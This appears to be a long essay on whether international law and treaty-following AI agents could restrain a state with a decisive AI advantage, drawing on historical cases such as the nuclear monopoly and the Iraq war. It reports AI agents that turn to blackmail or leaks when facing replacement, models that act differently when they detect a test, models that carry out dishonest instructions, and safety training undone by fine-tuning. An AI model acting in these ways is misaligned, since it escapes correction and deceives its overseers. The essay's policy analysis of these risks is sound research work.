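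Krisch had developed part of this argument in *More equal than the rest* (2003), a chapter in *United States Hegemony and the Foundations of International Law*. That volume, edited by Michael Byers and Georg Nolte, reached mixed conclusions on whether American dominance was changing the basis of the legal system, including the equality of states and the way custom forms. Krisch cites Stephen Toope's chapter on custom, "Powerful but unpersuasive?", for the point that strong states have often failed to turn their preferences into general rules.

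A state can do more lasting damage to a rule by reshaping it than by breaking it. Victims of a breach can still cite the rule and demand reparation, but once the state gets the rule changed, the same conduct is lawful and no reparation is owed. A dominant state could therefore have an excellent record of complying with law that barely restrains it. How much the law still restrains the state depends on how the state changes the rules.

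A state can negotiate an exception for itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. A treaty on AI might likewise let one state train systems that are forbidden to everyone else. But the five may not give nuclear weapons to others, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They have mostly kept the first promise, which is in their interest, and all five still have nuclear weapons. Other countries don't always agree to exceptions. In the 1990s they refused to exempt American mines in Korea from the treaty banning landmines, and the United States did not join.

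The United States has stayed out of many other treaties, sometimes after helping to write them. Krisch looked at treaties deposited with the UN that more than half of all states had ratified. By 2004, the United States had joined 60 percent of those made since the Second World War, against an average of 79 percent for other states and 93 percent for the other members of the G8, a group of large economies. A state that stays out of a treaty is bound only by any customary law on the same subject.

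A state that joins a treaty can attach reservations, which exclude or change particular obligations. The United States attached so many to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that the committee monitoring the treaty thought the country had accepted only what was already American law. A promise to keep existing law requires no immediate change, but it can restrain a later government that wants to repeal that law. International law forbids reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, though often no court has the power to strike them down.

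Withdrawing from a treaty is more visible. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and it left when the notice period ended. McLachlan (2019) argues that international law restricts withdrawal because the other parties have an interest in it too, and that national courts can help enforce these restrictions. A notice period is a minor nuisance for most states, but in a race to build superhuman AI, a rival might catch up within six months, or other governments might at least have time to prepare.

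A state can keep a treaty but change what it requires by reinterpreting it. An essay on Verfassungsblog draws on the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, who describes states as competing to make their own reading of the law the general one. Dominant states have an advantage, and President Trump's comment that it depends on "your definition of international law" is an unusually frank example of the temptation to use it. They are restrained by the need to persuade somebody and by the risk that a rival will use the same argument, as Kennedy's lawyers feared over Cuba.

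New custom is harder to control, as Britain discovered when it tried to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. It had the world's strongest navy and wanted a general right to stop and search foreign ships. International conferences between 1817 and 1822 produced almost nothing, and even British courts rejected the argument that slave traders were legally like pirates. Britain then had to obtain much of what it wanted by consent, negotiating treaties with one country after another. It also claimed a right to check whether ships were flying a false flag, which angered France and led to a confrontation with the United States. In 1858 the House of Commons accepted that Britain had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime.

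The United States was more successful in 1945, when President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed next to its coast. Other countries accepted the principle, and it became law. But a state that creates a customary rule can't reserve it for itself. Chile and Peru soon made much larger claims, extending 200 nautical miles out to sea, which the United States opposed.

A dominant state is least constrained when it uses its own domestic law to set rules for other countries. The US Congress has required the president to assess other countries each year on matters such as drug control and human rights, and has tied aid or sanctions to the results. Since 1996, American courts have also been able to hear certain claims against governments that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Foreign governments have no vote on these rules, and the United States does not apply them to itself.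 A state that controlled the best AI could likewise require countries to follow its rules in order to get access. It would lose some legitimacy, but only its own judges and legislators could stop it.

Krisch rightly presents his historical cases as illustrations rather than a test, because a theory in which dominant states may use, avoid, reshape or replace the law fits almost anything they do. He claims more definitely that a state turning away from international law has to spend more on force and rewards, so he expects that only states with "extreme superiority" can abandon much of it. This gives little reason to hope that the law would restrain a state with a decisive advantage, since its superiority would be greater than that of any empire he studied.

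### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use this monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic country would let only firm allies build atomic weapons and would destroy the capacity of anyone else who tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Officials discussed preventive war but never made it policy. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

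The official American proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the UN in June 1946. It called for an international authority to own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mines, and to inspect all countries. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would get rid of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it never took effect.

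The Baruch Plan resembles Ikenberry's bargain, because the United States offered to exchange a temporary lead for lasting rules. But it would have kept its bombs until its rivals were under inspection, and afterwards only its scientists would have known from experience how to build one. Truman privately told Baruch not to throw away "our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. The episode is decent evidence that a leading state may offer to limit itself on conditions that suit it, but not that it will accept limits, since the Soviets refused and the United States never had to carry out its offer.

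The United States also gained little from its atomic bombs in ordinary disputes. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans and British supplied the city by air. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic weapons.

The simplest explanation for this restraint is that the United States had few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948, and crews needed days to assemble each one. A military study in May 1949 estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, as one plan proposed, would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The Americans had meanwhile cut their forces from about 12 million to 1.5 million in two years, because voters wanted the soldiers home.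 They also thought they had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. Shortly before the first Soviet test, the CIA's best guess for that date was mid-1953.

Other explanations are moral. A surprise attack would have killed huge numbers of people in a country that had just been an ally. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces a growing taboo against nuclear weapons to these years. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, gives both kinds of reason, saying that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union give in and that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans.

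The military reasons were probably enough on their own, so the case can't show what moral reasons would have achieved without them. It shows even less about the effect of law, because there is little sign that the UN Charter's ban on aggression, in force since October 1945, was decisive.

A state with a decisive advantage would not face the same shortage of weapons or an army it couldn't stop. Moral revulsion might remain, but it would be weaker if the state could disarm its rival without bloodshed, as Forethought imagines. Many people who would never agree to bomb seventy cities might accept a cyberattack that wrecked a rival's data centres and killed nobody.

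### Kuwait, Kosovo and Iraq

A dominant state can benefit from winning other states' consent, as the United States did in the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council voted 12 to 2, with China abstaining, to allow states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out within six weeks of that deadline. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost, and Saudi Arabia provided the main bases.

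The authorisation may not have affected the decision to fight, because the United States believed that it could lawfully defend Kuwait at Kuwait's request without it. Law is more likely to have affected where the war stopped. The coalition did not march on Baghdad, and President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that occupying Iraq would have exceeded the UN mandate and ruined the precedent they wanted to set. The mandate added to the practical reasons they already had for stopping, since they also feared that the coalition would fall apart and that American troops would be stuck in a hostile country.

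By 1999 the Soviet Union was gone and no country came close to American military power. That March, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. It did not have the UN Security Council's permission and expected Russia to veto any request. According to James Rubin, then the State Department's spokesman, the British foreign secretary mentioned that his lawyers had doubts, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told him to get new lawyers.

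NATO governments still defended the war in public. Krisch notes that the United States pointed to a humanitarian catastrophe, and that some Western states wanted the war to be an exception that set no precedent. An independent commission later called it illegal but legitimate. When the bombing ended in June, the Western powers went back to the Council, which placed Kosovo under UN administration. Russia nonetheless cited Kosovo as a precedent when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

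The United States tried harder to get Security Council approval before invading Iraq in 2003. In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to disarm and warned of serious consequences. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution but gave up when they could not get it passed, and the invasion began in March. The United States argued that Iraq had broken the 1991 ceasefire terms, and that this revived the permission to use force that the Council had granted in 1990 to free Kuwait. Most international lawyers rejected this argument because it let a few states decide for themselves when the Council's old permission applied again.

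By 2014 the US Congress had approved roughly $800 billion for the Iraq War, and allies paid a much smaller share than they had for the 1991 Gulf War. Eight years of occupation cost far more than six weeks of fighting, so the difference in cost can't be attributed simply to the lack of a UN resolution. Still, a resolution would probably have brought in more money and troops, and perhaps access through Turkey.

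In all three cases the United States fought when it wanted to, with or without the Council's authorisation. That supports Brooks and Wohlforth on the decision to use force. Ikenberry's argument seems stronger on the burden of war, which was much easier to share in the authorised war. Krisch describes American conduct after 1998 most accurately. By his count, the United States claimed four major new grounds for force in five years, including pre-emptive self-defence and the right to enforce the Council's decisions without its approval. It did not get all of them accepted.

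### What consent would be worth to a state with superhuman AI

The United States needed Saudi bases in 1991 and welcomed other countries' money. After 1945 it wanted Europe's markets, and it wanted Europe's soldiers because it faced a Soviet rival. Krisch points out that a state with one great rival takes more care to look legitimate, since any ally it loses may help the other side. A state with superhuman AI might have machines to do the work and the fighting, an economy that hardly needed foreign customers, and no rival for a discontented ally to join.

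In the earlier example of the fifty countries and their data centres, if robots and cyberattacks reduced the cost of force from 2 per country to 0.4, coercion would cost 20 in total. AI would also reduce the cost of inspections, say from 10 to 2, so a treaty with the same concessions as before would cost 22. The state would then be slightly better off using force.

But the state could also offer the fifty countries a worse treaty, rather than keep the old one or use force. Consent would still cost it less than force as long as its concessions cost less than 18, and the countries might well accept them to avoid an attack. If AI cut the cost of force to 0.04 per country, the state would have no reason to concede anything. So the state might sign and carefully observe a treaty that put few limits on it. This seems more likely than open contempt for law, and it is also harder to criticise. The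 threat behind the treaty might make it void, but somebody would have to act on that.

Insurance against decline could be a better reason for restraint. Suppose the leading state would give up 5 units of benefit by joining strong institutions, but would lose 60 if it later declined without them. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of decline is above about 8 percent, and past leaders could rarely have put their own chance below that. Ikenberry wrote in 2000 that the United States led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries. A quarter of a century later, *The End of the US-Backed International Order* takes the decline of American power as its key assumption.

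A dominant state has reason to keep international law as insurance against losing its lead. Superhuman AI might remove that reason if it let the state stop others from ever catching up. Leaders who weren't certain that their advantage would last would still have some reason to keep the law, unless they chose to make the advantage permanent by force.

Some officials may never make this calculation. Krisch wrote in 2004 that no great power could establish direct colonial rule any more, because its leaders would find the idea inconceivable and wouldn't weigh the consequences. Trump's statement in 2026 that he wanted to own Greenland makes that less convincing as a rule about all leaders, but it may still be true of many of the people who would have to carry out their orders.

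Even in a state that never declines, leaders lose elections, fall out with colleagues and die. A president who trusted herself with a decisive advantage might not trust her successor with it, and might accept legal limits now to bind the next government. No foreign power could enforce those limits, so people and institutions inside the state would have to.

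## Courts, officials and the AI systems that may replace them

A president who orders an illegal act usually needs many people to carry it out. Lawyers must find a justification, legislators may have to provide the money, and soldiers or engineers must do the work. Any of them can object, delay or call a journalist. This resistance comes from within the state, so it could restrain even a state with a decisive advantage, but it depends on people whose jobs AI could take over.

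Foreign ministries employ legal advisers, and many armies have lawyers who review targets before an attack. Courts can overrule a government if an international rule is also part of domestic law. Legislatures can refuse consent, as the British House of Commons did in August 2013 when it rejected, by 285 votes to 272, a government motion supporting possible strikes on Syria. The motion failed partly because members remembered how an earlier government had justified the war in Iraq.

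Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a court may convict them if they obey. In March 1968 American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some survivors and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He saved lives, but many soldiers had obeyed the order to kill, and the army hid the massacre for more than a year.

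Officials may also face prosecution abroad. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia, nearly all of them CIA officers, of kidnapping a Muslim cleric in Milan. None went to prison in Italy, but they risked arrest if they travelled in Europe. A state with a decisive advantage could probably stop other countries from prosecuting its officials, so the threat of prosecution would constrain it less as its lead grew.

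### Koh's theory of compliance

Harold Koh, the former State Department lawyer, argued in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) that states obey a rule most reliably once it is part of their own law and routine. In his account, governments, companies and campaigners in a dispute argue about what the rule means, often before a court or committee, and arrive at a reading of it. The state then absorbs that reading into its statutes, court decisions, manuals and budgets. Officials then follow the rule because their office works that way, and a leader who wants to break it has to overcome the bureaucracy first.

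One of Koh's examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have let it test missile defences in space. Senators and former negotiators objected, Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the old reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading. Fear of the Soviet response may also have helped preserve it. But the treaty's domestic defenders could not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2002.

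Koh's account is more useful than a general appeal to habit because it identifies who defends a rule and where. But it is hard to disprove, since whenever a state breaks a rule, Koh can reply that the state had not fully absorbed it.

Harold Koh's career shows how much latitude a legal adviser has in interpreting the law. In 2011, as the State Department's Legal Adviser, he argued that American air operations over Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a US statute that limits military action without Congress's approval. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department disagreed, but President Obama sided with Koh.

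### The interrogation memoranda and *Hamdan*

The ban on torture should be an easy case for Koh, because the United States had joined the Convention against Torture and Congress had made torture abroad a crime. Yet in August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the whole executive branch, told the White House that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as that of organ failure or death. In a second opinion that day, the office approved waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Interrogators could now assume that the department would not prosecute them for methods it had approved.

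Other government lawyers resisted. Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, objected to harsh methods at the Guantánamo Bay prison, and in January 2003 the Defense Secretary withdrew his approval of several of them. In June 2004 the first of the August opinions leaked to the press. Jack Goldsmith, who wrote the sceptical *The Limits of International Law* with Eric Posner, was the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and he withdrew the opinion within weeks. But his successors approved the same techniques on other grounds, and it took a new president to ban them in 2009. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody for writing the opinions or for acting within them.

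The Supreme Court had a quicker effect. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, faced trial at Guantánamo before a military commission that President George W. Bush had created without asking Congress. The government assigned a navy lawyer, Charles Swift, to defend him, and Swift helped him challenge the whole system. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court ruled 5–3 that the commissions were unlawful. Congress had required the commissions to comply with the laws of war, and the Court held that these included Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for the treatment and trial of prisoners.

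About a week later the Pentagon told its forces to apply Common Article 3, and in September Bush moved fourteen prisoners from secret CIA prisons to Guantánamo. This is fairly good evidence of constraint, because no foreign government had forced the change and the administration had insisted for more than four years that the article did not protect al-Qaeda. However, in October, less than four months after the ruling, the president's allies in Congress undid much of it by authorising new commissions, barring prisoners from relying on the Geneva Conventions in court and narrowing the list of war crimes for which Americans could face trial.

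The written law was at least as clear on torture as on military commissions, but different people interpreted it. Independent judges decided Hamdan's case, while lawyers who worked for the president wrote the interrogation opinions. Koh's theory probably needs to be qualified, because a rule that a state has absorbed into its law still depends on interpreters the leader doesn't control.

### British advice on Iraq

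In January 2003 Michael Wood, the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, told the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, that invading Iraq without a further Security Council resolution would be unlawful. Straw did not accept the advice. On 7 March the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair in writing that another resolution was the safest course. He thought there was a reasonable case for going ahead without one, but he was not confident that a court would agree.

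This was not firm enough for Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, who wanted a clear assurance before he sent troops into battle. By 13 March the Attorney General had concluded that the better view was that the war would be lawful. Four days later he gave Parliament a short written answer with none of his earlier doubts, and the next day the House of Commons backed the invasion by 412 votes to 149. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. An official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the way the government had decided there was a legal basis for the war was far from satisfactory.

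The government had to answer the question because soldiers needed legal cover, but this did not ensure that the answer was independent. Domestic courts offered little help either. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression was a crime under international law but not under English law.

### What happens when machines do the work

The people who resisted all had something that an AI agent may lack, such as a conscience, a reputation or a fear of prison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI henchman", an agent loyal only to its principal (the person or body it works for). It breaks the law if it predicts that the principal won't be caught, or that the benefit to the principal will outweigh the penalty.

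Such an agent would have no career to lose, and the threat of sanctions or arrest abroad would not deter it. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that such agents would be less likely to leak, so they could share details of an illegal plan more freely than human conspirators can. They might also be better than people at hiding their actions and who ordered them.

The fewer people a secret plan needs, the less likely it is to be exposed. Suppose that a secret attack on a rival's data centres needs 5,000 people, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is less than 1 percent. If AI reduces the number to 50, that chance rises to about 95 percent. The assumption of independence is unrealistic because people influence one another, and exposure does not always stop a plan. But a leader who needs only 50 people can also choose them for loyalty.

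Suing the people responsible may become harder too. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner in an American state who goes blind after his warden secretly stops his medicine to punish him. He can sue a human warden. If an AI warden tricks the medical staff into stopping the medicine, he may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the staff acted innocently and the state has immunity. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of about forty scholars at Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss such problems. Participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

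Automation could also improve compliance with the law. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of panic or revenge, even when their government wants them to behave lawfully. AI troops would not act from either motive, so a government that sincerely wants to follow the law might break fewer rules with them than with human troops. Automation is most dangerous when the order itself is unlawful, and such orders matter most for a state trying to seize lasting control.

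### Asking people and machines to cheat

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

In an experiment where participants reported die rolls, about 95 percent were honest when they did the reporting themselves. When others delegated it to a machine and had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75 percent stayed honest. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 percent did. Those who set a goal could get the machine to cheat without spelling out the lie, which is roughly what a minister does when she asks for a result and leaves the method to her staff.

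In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human or AI agents. They did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines were more likely to obey. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases and the AI models in roughly 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

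The stakes were tiny, so a system that fakes a die roll might still refuse to help with a massacre, and developers have since replaced the models. But the results support the fear that replacing human agents removes a large share of refusals, and suggest that the share depends on how people design and instruct the AI system.

### How models handle international law

Few experiments have directly tested whether AI systems would comply with international law. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight leading models with requests that plainly violated international humanitarian law. Most models refused most of the requests, but those that used technical language or asked for computer code were more likely to succeed. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. At least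 one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every simulation. Payne was studying strategy and did not measure legal compliance, so his results show only that the models did not treat nuclear use as off limits when acting for states.

There is more research on whether models understand the law. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial contest in international law. Judges gave them average to superior marks, some close to perfect, but found the substantive analysis weaker than the organisation. Models are improving quickly at such tasks. In their report on the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned at most a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

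An AI model can reach a good answer by a bad method. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how lawyers identify customary international law, and the models correctly described the search for state practice and for states' belief that the law requires it. Further questioning showed that the models had reached their own conclusions through a general literature search, which brought in unsuitable material such as reports by campaign groups.

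An AI agent may also know a rule and still break it. In other tests that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, leading agents faced replacement by a newer model or a change in their assigned goals. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to. An agent that leaks to protect itself would not be an adequate substitute for officials like Wilmshurst or Mora.

### Designing an agent to refuse

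O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments should use only law-following AI, at least in roles where lawlessness would threaten lives or liberty. Such an agent obeys its principal except when doing so would break the law. Today's models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so developers wouldn't have to translate each rule into code, which earlier writers assumed would be necessary. Developers could instead train an agent to look up the law, reason about it, and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

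O'Keefe and colleagues connect this to H. L. A. Hart's point that people can accept a rule even when nobody threatens them. An AI agent could behave as if it accepted the law in that way without having any beliefs. In Koh's terms, its designers would build in from the start what a state normally absorbs over decades.

The proposal would also place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and finds parallels in existing law, including one in Spain, but questions whether developers can make agents follow the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on domestic law, especially constitutional and criminal law, so a law-following agent would respect a treaty only as far as domestic law required. After *Hamdan*, an American agent might have refused to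 run the old military commissions, but a British agent asked to help invade Iraq in 2003 would have found no crime of aggression in English law to justify refusing.

Treaty-following AI deals with this gap. Two or more states designate a treaty and agree that their AI agents will refuse any action that breaches it. The states can write a much longer text than human officials could easily use, with separate rules for particular military bases or undersea cables. The text limits what the agents will do without making them parties to the treaty or giving them duties under it. The agents would treat the agreement as binding even if it were non-binding between the governments.

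### An order to delay a rival

Suppose two countries have promised that their agents will not "interfere with the operation" of data centres on an agreed list. One country is ahead in AI development, and its security minister tells an agent to delay the other's next training run by three months.

The agent first checks the goal. The treaty doesn't forbid a country from slowing a rival by lawful means, so the agent looks for plans and finds three: breaking into the cooling system of a listed data centre, planting faulty software at a foreign company that supplies the centre's transformers, and outbidding the rival for a shipment of chips.

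The agent then compares each plan with the treaty. The break-in is plainly interference, while buying chips is ordinary competition. The plan involving the supplier is harder to classify, because the supplier is not on the list and is in a third country. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the agent has to read the words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. That purpose is to let each side train its systems undisturbed, and faulty transformers would disturb that training. The agent also checks later agreements between the two countries and past rulings by any tribunal the treaty set up.

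Next, the agent estimates the chance that each plan would breach the treaty. Suppose the estimates are 98 percent for the break-in, 70 percent for the supplier and 2 percent for the chips, and the two countries have set the acceptable risk at 10 percent. The agent would refuse the first two plans, explain why and offer the third. To save computing power, agents could skip the full analysis for routine acts, reuse the reasoning from similar cases, or ask a specialised legal agent.

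Whether an army of treaty-following machines would go to war depends heavily on how much legal risk it is allowed to take. In his opinion of 7 March 2003, Lord Goldsmith wrote that a reasonable case could be made for the legality of invading Iraq without a further UN resolution, but he doubted that a court would agree. The machines would have invaded if a reasonable case had been enough, but not if they could accept only a 10 percent risk of acting illegally.

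After the refusal, the minister could accept the third plan or ask the tribunal to rule on the second. She could also order people to do the job, which would bring back the risk of refusals and leaks. Or she could try to change the agent, the treaty or its interpretation.

### Replacing the agent or leaving the treaty

A government that controls the model and its computers may be able to change the agent quite easily. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

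O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require every government AI agent to pass a test and receive a certificate before it starts work, much as it bars people with serious criminal convictions from many security jobs. They also suggest that other government agents could refuse to deal with an uncertified agent, chips could be designed not to run it, and courts could set aside its orders. These measures would work reasonably well against a rogue minister, because someone else in the government would control the certificates, but much less well against a leadership that controlled the legislature, the courts and the chip factories.

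States could also require today's agents to make sure that any later models they help build follow the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses this option but raises the concerns that few governments would grant agents the broad access and authority they would need, and that a faulty agent could do great damage with them.

The minister might instead advise her government to leave the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when a treaty should allow this. If the treaty requires notice, the agents would keep refusing until the notice period ended, so the government could not withdraw and attack on the same day. But the government could wait, and if its lead was safe for decades, the delay would barely help its rivals.

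### Who decides what the treaty means

A government might prefer to keep the treaty and have its own lawyers tell the agents what it means. The interrogation opinions show how far government lawyers can stretch a reading. Even without that guidance, an agent could drift towards whatever reading suits its government, because developers train many models partly on human approval, which can teach a model to give the answer its user wants.

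Governments could also corrupt the evidence that AI systems would use to interpret treaties. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by looking at how its members have applied it, and a propaganda campaign could invent a record of that practice. Researchers reported in 2025 that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

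An AI agent could rely only on certified records and follow the rulings of a joint tribunal. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases in advance to guide agents before a crisis. An agent could instead predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many questions about executive power never reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore any chance that the president would pardon the offender or bribe the judge. A joint tribunal seems better for treaties, as long as both sides keep accepting its judges. A dominant state might stop accepting them, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

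### Whether other states can check

A foreign government can't see which model is running in a secret data centre. A state could show it an AI agent that follows treaties while using another that would break them for its actual operations elsewhere.

*Treaty-Following AI* discusses several partial remedies: checking that nobody has altered an approved model, measuring a data centre's energy use, which could expose undeclared computation, and using a shared server to audit samples of an agent's legal reasoning. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power, but an illegal operation might need only a small part of a government's computers. The remedies also require the government's cooperation, and a state with a decisive advantage could expel the inspectors. They are much more promising if states install them while their capabilities are still roughly equal.

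### Mistakes, concealment and thin law

Even a government that sincerely wants its AI agents to obey the law may not get agents that do. Kolt (2026) reports in *Superintelligence and Law* that telling an agent to comply with the law can improve its compliance in some tests, but he expects this to become less reliable as systems become more capable. They might avoid open breaches but commit ones that people can't detect. Some models already recognise when researchers are testing them and behave differently, so a good test result may not predict what they do in a real crisis. Developers could use other AI systems to inspect them, but would then have to trust those systems too.

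Dividing a prohibited attack among a hundred agents creates another weakness, because each may conclude that its own small part is lawful. Human organisations have the same problem, but people sometimes guess what their colleagues are doing and object. Copies of one model might also all make the same mistake, whereas human lawyers tend to disagree.

Defenders of law-following AI don't need to show that it is perfect. Most human agents in the die-roll studies refused the worst instructions, but a sizeable minority obeyed. An agent that refused 90 percent of unlawful orders would do better than many armies have. However, a minister can give an AI the same order a thousand times, slightly reworded, and may need only one copy to agree. If she asked people instead, each refusal would leave another person who knew about the plan.

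Kolt also asks whether existing law is good enough for such systems to follow. Many rules depend on human ideas such as intention or what a reasonable person would do. Billions of fast decisions could also each be lawful and still cause great harm together. For example, a state's AI agents might buy up a small country's debts, land and software suppliers without breaking any treaty, until the country's government could no longer refuse that state anything. Kolt concedes that law has long had to deal, with mixed success, with corporations and governments, which are also more powerful than any individual. The objection is strong if the aim is to make AI behave well in general, but weaker against a narrower promise not to invade a neighbour or sabotage its data centres, because the existing rules there are fairly clear and the main problem is getting states to keep them.

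Another worry is that the agents may come to write the rules they follow. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a "constitution" to guide their behaviour. Kolt notes that several Claude models contributed to the text, and that compliance with the law was not among its absolute constraints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every model's constitution could in principle begin with a required section that overrides the rest, and Kolt suggests that this section could contain law. If a dominant state's AI also drafted its treaties and advised its judges, the state's agents might never have to refuse an order, because the drafts would already permit whatever the government wanted.

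## Promises made before the advantage exists

The leading state can program its AI to respect a treaty, but it may want to remove that constraint once nobody can punish it for a breach. Other countries can anticipate this, and they have to decide, while they can still slow the leading state down, whether to rely on its promises.

### The commitment problem

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that expect the same result would both do better to agree on it without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that governments hide their strength and bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides want a promise kept but one side will later have reason to break it. This problem can cause a war even if the governments agree about who would win.

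Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings help states keep trade agreements because a cheated state can retaliate, but a dead gunslinger can't, and neither could a state that had lost its independence.

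Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same structure in preventive wars, civil wars and coups. One side is vulnerable now but expects to become much stronger. To avoid a fight, it has to promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting today. Once it is stronger, it would rather not keep that promise. If power shifts far and fast enough, the opponent expects the promise to be broken and fights while it still can.

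Powell states the condition exactly. Let M₁ be what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting, M₂ what its opponent could secure, B the total value of everything they might divide, and δ the weight they give to the next period. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

In a simple case with very patient states, suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. Its opponent fights now if Δ(1 − d) > d. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting. If the war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to start it, but if it would destroy only 5 percent, just over 5 points is enough. This is worrying for AI because sabotaging a training run would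 destroy far less than a war, so a smaller shift in power could provoke it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superhuman AI. It concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. The size of the risk depends on whether leaders expect such a shift in power, and many may not.

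### A promise of 30

Suppose the leading state expects its AI to produce a surplus worth 100 and promises a rival 30 of it. Once the leader has a decisive advantage, it would need to concede only 5 to avoid trouble. The rival could sabotage the project now, which would leave the rival with 20 and the leader with 40. Both would do better than that if the leader kept its promise, because the leader would get 70 and the rival 30. But the rival expects the leader to concede only 5, so it chooses sabotage.

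The leader gains 25 by breaking the promise. If doing so also meant forfeiting something worth more than 25, the leader would keep the promise, and the rival could safely wait. But others must still be able to collect the forfeit once the leader is dominant. A deposit in a foreign bank, for example, is useless if the leader can take over the bank. If others had only an even chance of collecting, the forfeit would have to be worth more than 50.

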